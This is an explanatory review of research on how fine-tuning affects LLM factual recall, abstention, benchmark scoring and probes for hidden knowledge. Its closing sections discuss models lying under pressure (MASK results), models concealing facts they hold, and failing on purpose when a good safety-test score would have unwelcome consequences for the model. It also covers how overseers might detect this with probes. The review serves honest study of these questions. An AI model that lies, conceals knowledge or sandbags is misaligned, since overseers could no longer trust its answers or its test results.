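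They compare three explanations. The model may have picked up a habit of guessing, as conjectured. New facts may use up limited storage and push out old ones. Or new facts may interfere with old facts about similar things, because the network represents similar names in similar ways.

To separate these explanations, the team taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model which real countries a set of invented places belonged to. Some places had plausible names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million facts with plausible names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with identifiers lowered it by between 0 and 4 points. If storage were the problem, the identifiers should have lowered accuracy about as much as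 the names did.

With 10,000 facts, the loss was 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for partly scrambled names, and 10.3 for plausible names. The loss was larger when the model's internal representations of the invented places more closely resembled those of real cities before any fine-tuning.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which the network stores a fact by linking an internal representation of its subject to an answer. Learning one new fact changes the scores of the possible answers for an old subject by

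change = *η* × *a* × *ρ*

where *η* is the learning rate, *a* depends on the answers involved and *ρ* measures the overlap between the two subjects' representations. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan a little towards Greece. The random identifier pushes just as hard, but *ρ* is so small that Milan barely moves. Many small pushes can add up until the wrong country overtakes Italy.

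This account led to a remedy called self-distillation. The developer first trains the model for one epoch on known facts and freezes a copy. While the model learns the new facts, a penalty discourages its output probabilities from drifting from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of about 15, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary training. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak under ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points under self-distillation. However, the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning ended only 2.6 points below where it had started, so the harm in realistic training may be modest.

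The identifier result is strong evidence against the storage explanation but weaker evidence against a habit of guessing. A model could learn to guess about unfamiliar place names in particular, and strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" would not lead it to extend that habit to Milan. Self-distillation doesn't settle the question either, because penalizing changed outputs would also suppress a new habit.

Interference also does not readily explain the spread to unseen relations. Kaplan and colleagues tested old facts from the same relations they had trained on, and the experiment with invented places used a single relation. In their formula, a new fact about Bergadena raises the score of "Greece", which could easily displace "Italy" as the location of Milan. It is harder to see how "Greece" would displace the name of a company's founder.

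Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, offer a better candidate for that part of the effect. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and taught the model about 2,000 of them before fine-tuning, so they knew exactly which facts were new. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute were about unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half after three epochs. Accuracy on real Wikidata questions fell too. Including some known examples of the attribute reduced the damage considerably, so a small batch of entirely new facts about one attribute can do more harm than a larger share of new facts mixed with familiar ones. The result also makes early stopping less reassuring, because three epochs is an ordinary length of training.

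The damage coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which the network weighs different parts of its input. After learning new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words. When the researchers added a penalty that kept attention close to its original pattern, accuracy on the affected attribute recovered substantially.

They then varied the wording and the meaning of test tasks separately. Tasks with similar wording but a different meaning lost 16.6 points, while tasks with the same meaning but different wording lost 6.7. The damage apparently depends more on shared wording than on shared meaning. That could explain the 2024 result, because Gekhman and colleagues chose unseen relations that required different knowledge, but the questions could still resemble the training questions in wording. For example, "Who founded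 X?" was new to the model, but its training set included "Where was X founded?" and "Who is X married to?". Researchers could test this explanation directly by rewording the questions for the unseen relations and checking whether the loss shrinks.

Dang and colleagues also found that ending the training with a small set of known facts largely repaired the damage, even for attributes those facts didn't cover. Mixing the same facts in throughout training worked less well. A few unrelated examples could hardly have retaught the lost answers, so at least some of those answers were probably still in the weights. Interference between similar names and weakened attention to names can both contribute to the damage, and neither rules out that the model also learned to guess to some extent.

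### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

All these experiments force the model to answer, so they provide little evidence about calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues came closer to testing it when they took the half-Unknown training set, replaced the answer to every Unknown question with "I don't know", and left the Known half unchanged.

At early stopping, the retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0% right. Comparing these accuracies overstates the benefit of abstaining, because they cover different sets of questions. Over the whole test, the retrained model was right on 0.587 × 61.8 = 36.3% of questions, fewer than the ordinary model, but it was wrong on only 22.4%, compared with 57.0%.

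| Training on Unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% | 43.0 | −14.0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% | 36.3 | 13.9 |

Which model is better therefore depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.19 points per wrong answer, and the abstaining model would score higher at any larger penalty. A trivia player might prefer the ordinary model, but someone looking up a drug dose should prefer the one that abstains.

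The model chose which questions to decline somewhat better than chance, since declining at random would have left its accuracy on the rest near 43%. Abstaining reduced right answers by 6.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 34.6. The model declined somewhat too often, abstaining on 41% of the test questions when SliCK classes only 33% as Unknown. After 50 epochs, its accuracy on answered questions was still 61.8%, but it answered fewer of them, so correct answers fell to 34.4% of the test questions.

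In this result, supervised training taught the model a useful boundary between questions to answer and questions to decline. Schulman and Goldberg had both doubted that supervised examples could teach a model when to admit ignorance, because the people who write the examples cannot see what the model knows. They looked instead to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each. The supervised training worked here because it used SliCK, which supplies the missing information by drawing 170 trial answers per question. The study does not prove good calibration, because it did not measure confidence levels and a model can decline sensibly while misjudging how likely its remaining answers are to be right.

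### Scoring that rewards guessing

Models still guess a lot even though teaching abstention is this effective, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that always signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is similar but guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher on such a benchmark because some of its guesses will be right. The same happened in the 2024 experiment, where the ordinary model led by 43.0 to 36.3.

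If a right answer scores one point, an error loses *k* points and declining scores zero, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). Answering is better than declining only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong, which requires well-calibrated confidence. Goldberg had suggested a similar reward for reinforcement learning, with high marks for right answers, fairly low marks for abstaining and strongly negative marks for errors, but warned that it is hard to get right. A model may never try "I don't know", or may come to overuse it.

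Kalai and colleagues think that adding a few hallucination benchmarks will not change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing, and they want those rescored. Their explanation is compatible with the conjecture about unknown facts, because a developer could remove every unfamiliar fact from the fine-tuning data and still prefer the version of a model that guesses.

One widely used benchmark, AA-Omniscience, does penalise wrong answers. Launched by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in November 2025, it rewards right answers and does not penalise refusals, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores zero. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. By that measure, training PaLM 2-S to abstain cut its rate from 100% to 35%, though under much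 easier conditions, because the model had been trained on questions of the same form.

Models differ widely on this measure. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It is a very small model that declined nearly every question it could not answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43. If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9%, so its hallucination rate was about 73%. These figures don't show how much of the guessing comes from unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning, from the rewards used later in training or from instructions to be helpful.

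A model that knows little can still get a low rate by declining to answer. Fable 5.1 scored well despite its high rate because it knew a lot, and it would have scored higher if it had declined more of the questions it got wrong.

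## Knowledge a model has but does not state

Training a model to say "I don't know" relies on the assumption that a model lacks a fact if it keeps getting the question wrong. Gekhman, Herzig and six colleagues tested that assumption in a 2025 study by comparing the knowledge encoded in three models' activations with the knowledge expressed in their outputs.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a model ranks many possible answers to a question. They score each answer using information from the model, pair every right answer with every plausible wrong one, and count the pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

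*K* = correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs

If *K* is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly according to that scoring method. External methods can use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, while internal methods can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external one, by a statistically significant margin.

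One question in the study is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, produced these scores for two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs:

| Answer | Right? | Output probability | Model's own verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
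| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Output probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. For the next column, the researchers showed the model each answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of a yes. The last column comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations as it processes the question and answer. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but its highest score is 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject every answer. Perfect knowledge in this sense depends only on the order of the answers, not on confidence.

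The team tested Gemma 2, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model grade them. The reference answer did not come up for 64% of questions, so they added it to the sampled answers in those cases. They trained the probe on 2,000 separate questions.

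In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe gave a higher *K* than any external method. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. The best external method was always the model's own verdict on a proposed answer, and Llama's gap was small mainly because its verdicts were good. People can therefore get some of what a model fails to produce by asking it to judge a proposed answer.

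For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. That share falls to 7.2% if the right answer must also have an output probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, because the spouse questions had an average of more than 200 wrong candidates each.

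Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised the models' accuracy only from 21.2%, with greedy decoding, to 23.7%. Accuracy would rise to 32.0% if the right answer were added to the samples whenever the model had failed to generate it. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only one percentage point from choosing by probe, because this method cannot help when the right answer is missing from the samples.

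### What does the probe read?

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues, five of whom later worked on the 2025 study, used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, with gains of 30 to 40 points on some kinds of error. They also found that when a probe trained on one task was applied to a different kind of task, it rarely did better than a method using output probabilities alone. A probe that works on trivia may therefore reveal little about a model's coding or medical advice.

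Detecting that the model is unsure might also help a probe label statements true or false without any knowledge of the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues reply that their test ranks answers to the same question. General uncertainty about the Volvo B58 would affect all six candidates alike, so it could not lead the probe to rank "Volvo Buses" first. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

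A different objection comes from a later paper, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Haller and colleagues added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order or translated them, then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. The probes separated true from false almost perfectly on one set of simple statements, but became less accurate as the text grew less like ordinary writing. The 2025 definition of *K* averages over all phrasings of a question, but the study that measured it used only one to save computation, so its results may depend on the wording. However, Haller and colleagues judged each statement separately, and a method based on output probabilities also became less accurate. Rewording might lower internal and external *K* together without closing the gap between them.

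Two other studies question whether probes detect truth or self-knowledge. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something stored, so a false answer based on a strong association looks much like a true one. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that another model's activations often predicted a model's success about as well as its own did. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none in mathematics. These probes read only the question, so they predict whether a model will be right, which is easier than identifying the right answer.

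Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a ROC AUC of 0.96, while the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with a ROC AUC of 0.89. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in ROC AUC was only 0.008.

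This is a good objection to studies that compare a probe only with a model's final answers. It is weaker against the 2025 study, which compared rankings, so a badly placed threshold could not have created the gap. But that study tested only three external methods, and its definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external method. A better way of prompting the model to judge answers might close some of the gap.

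Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text could predict correctness as well as a probe. The 2025 probe may have a similar weakness. Its correct training examples were the model's top answers that exactly matched the reference, while its incorrect ones came from very random sampling. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer tidy, standard names, like the reference answers the researchers added. Adding wrong names from Wikidata to the candidates would test this.

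### Evidence without a probe

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid these problems by measuring stored facts through behaviour. Gekhman is a co-author, though Herzig is not. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the passage leading up to each fact. If a model could usually complete the passage, or answer a question placed after it, they counted the fact as encoded. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club.

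The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first. Rare facts were the main difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. However, it directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

Some of this difference comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A passage of about 100 words may also help a model infer an answer it has not stored. Still, the models did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from a list, so they had evidently learned the connection.

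A much smaller hint can also work. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the right answer, which may be a few letters or a whole word. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with longer answers, while random first tokens lowered accuracy. The hint gives away some information about the answer. It also has to come from someone who already knows the answer, so the method can diagnose recall failures but can't fix them.

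### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Reasoning can help a model recall facts without any outside hint. In their 2026 recall study, Gekhman and colleagues tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning consistently increased the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once. Most of the questions needed only one fact, and the complex ones did not clearly benefit more, so breaking problems into steps cannot explain the improvement.

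One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. One copy of the phrase helped less, so the extra computation itself must be useful. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens. Accuracy with ordinary reasoning was about 28%, which suggests that computation alone provides most of the gain on a single attempt.

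With many attempts, the content of the reasoning matters more. The team extracted the facts the model had recalled, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a short list. Even with reasoning switched off, the list worked better than filler of the same length and provided most of the benefit of full reasoning. In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal until it had a list of the first nine.

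But the recalled facts may be false. The researchers had a model with web search check every fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right after traces with only true facts, compared with 26.4% after traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the team also compared traces for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate after flawed traces against its rate after clean ones. Equal rates would give a slope of 1, but the fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so the difference persists, although it looks smaller than in the pooled figures. This does not prove that false facts cause wrong answers, because the same faulty recall could produce both. Inserting a false fact into a clean trace would be a more direct test.

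In a simulation, keeping only reasoning traces with at least one factual claim and no false ones raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. This filtering is of limited use when answering questions, since a system that can search the web to check its reasoning could look up the answer instead. It makes more sense during training, where Gekhman and Herzig suggest rewarding factually supported intermediate steps.

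Nobody has yet shown that rewarding supported steps works better than rewarding correct answers alone. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded only correct answers when training a 20-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA. The reasoning did not look consistently better, and the model often just reached the right answer sooner. Rewarding supported steps could make the reasoning easier to trust, but the filler experiment suggests that some useful computation never appears in the text, so a checker could not assess it.

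### When is a fact unknown?

Given these results, some of the facts labeled Unknown in the fine-tuning study were probably in the model's weights. SliCK labels a fact Unknown if a model fails to produce it in 170 attempts, but the 2025 study found facts that a model failed to produce in 1,000 attempts even though the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. This happened on about one in six of the questions for which every sample was wrong. That proportion may not apply to the fine-tuning study, which used a different model and different prompts.

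Training on Unknown facts did damage in experiments, and that result holds even if the label is wrong for some of them. The explanation changes, however, because the model may have been learning to produce answers it already stored for some of these facts. The remedy may also need to change, since training a model to say "I don't know" to every Unknown question may teach it to deny knowledge that a probe could find.

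### Is the model being dishonest?

If a model knows the answer and says something else, it seems natural to call it dishonest. The argument has four premises:

1. The model's activations rank the right answer above the wrong ones.
2. A model whose activations do this believes the right answer.
3. The model states a different answer.
4. Stating something one does not believe is dishonest.

The experiments support the first premise for a minority of questions, subject to the doubts about probes. The third is a plain observation, and the fourth follows from the definition of honesty that Evans and colleagues use. The second is the weakest, because a probe can extract information that the model does not use when it answers, just as an X-ray can show a doctor a fracture that the patient doesn't know about.

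Ren and colleagues, who created the MASK benchmark, expect a belief to guide behaviour. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. The 2025 study did not test related facts like this. Gemma gives the answer "BMW" a probability of 76% without any pressure to answer falsely, so by the MASK standard it probably believes the answer is BMW and is making a sincere error. Ren and colleagues also define a lie as a statement intended to make someone accept a falsehood. The hidden-knowledge experiments gave the models no reason to mislead, and the prompt for Llama and Mistral included an instruction to try their best to find the correct answer.

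Concealment requires more evidence than a wrong answer and a favourable probe:

| Case | Neutral question | Question that rewards a falsehood | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Wrong | Wrong | Does not favour the right answer |
| Recall fails | Wrong | Wrong | Favours the right answer |
| The model lies under pressure | Right | Wrong | Favours the right answer |
| The model always conceals the fact | Wrong | Wrong | Favours the right answer |

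MASK identifies the third case without a probe. Ten leading models from early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of its tests. But it would record the fourth case as a false belief, and it does not count withholding information as a lie.

Research on eliciting latent knowledge addresses the fourth case by looking for ways to make a model report information it holds even when its training favours a different answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic test for whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. The method gives a model several candidate answers and uses its activations to identify the one it recognises. Across eight models, it found the known answer with 70–87% balanced accuracy, compared with 28–40% for facts the models did not know. Recognition stayed high when a model was hiding the answer and fell when researchers had removed the knowledge.

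This can separate a model that has a fact from one that lacks it, but it gives the same result for failed recall and permanent concealment, so an overseer would need other evidence to distinguish them. If extra reasoning or filler text brings out the answer, failed recall becomes more likely. If the model fails only on questions where a good score would have unwelcome consequences for it, concealment becomes more likely.

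### What a probe could tell an overseer

An overseer could use a probe to find and recheck answers that conflict with the ranking in the model's activations. The probe could not prove that a model is hiding nothing, since a simple classifier may miss information that a better one would find. Probing also requires access to the activations, which outsiders do not have for most leading commercial models.

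More fundamentally, a probe only ranks the answers someone gives it. For the 9% of questions where the model never produced the right answer, the researchers supplied it from their dataset. An overseer who wants to learn something that only the model knows cannot supply the answer. The method is better suited to checking whether the model knows an answer the overseer already has. For instance, an overseer could check whether dangerous information is gone after an attempt to remove it, or whether a poor score on a safety test reflects a real lack of knowledge.
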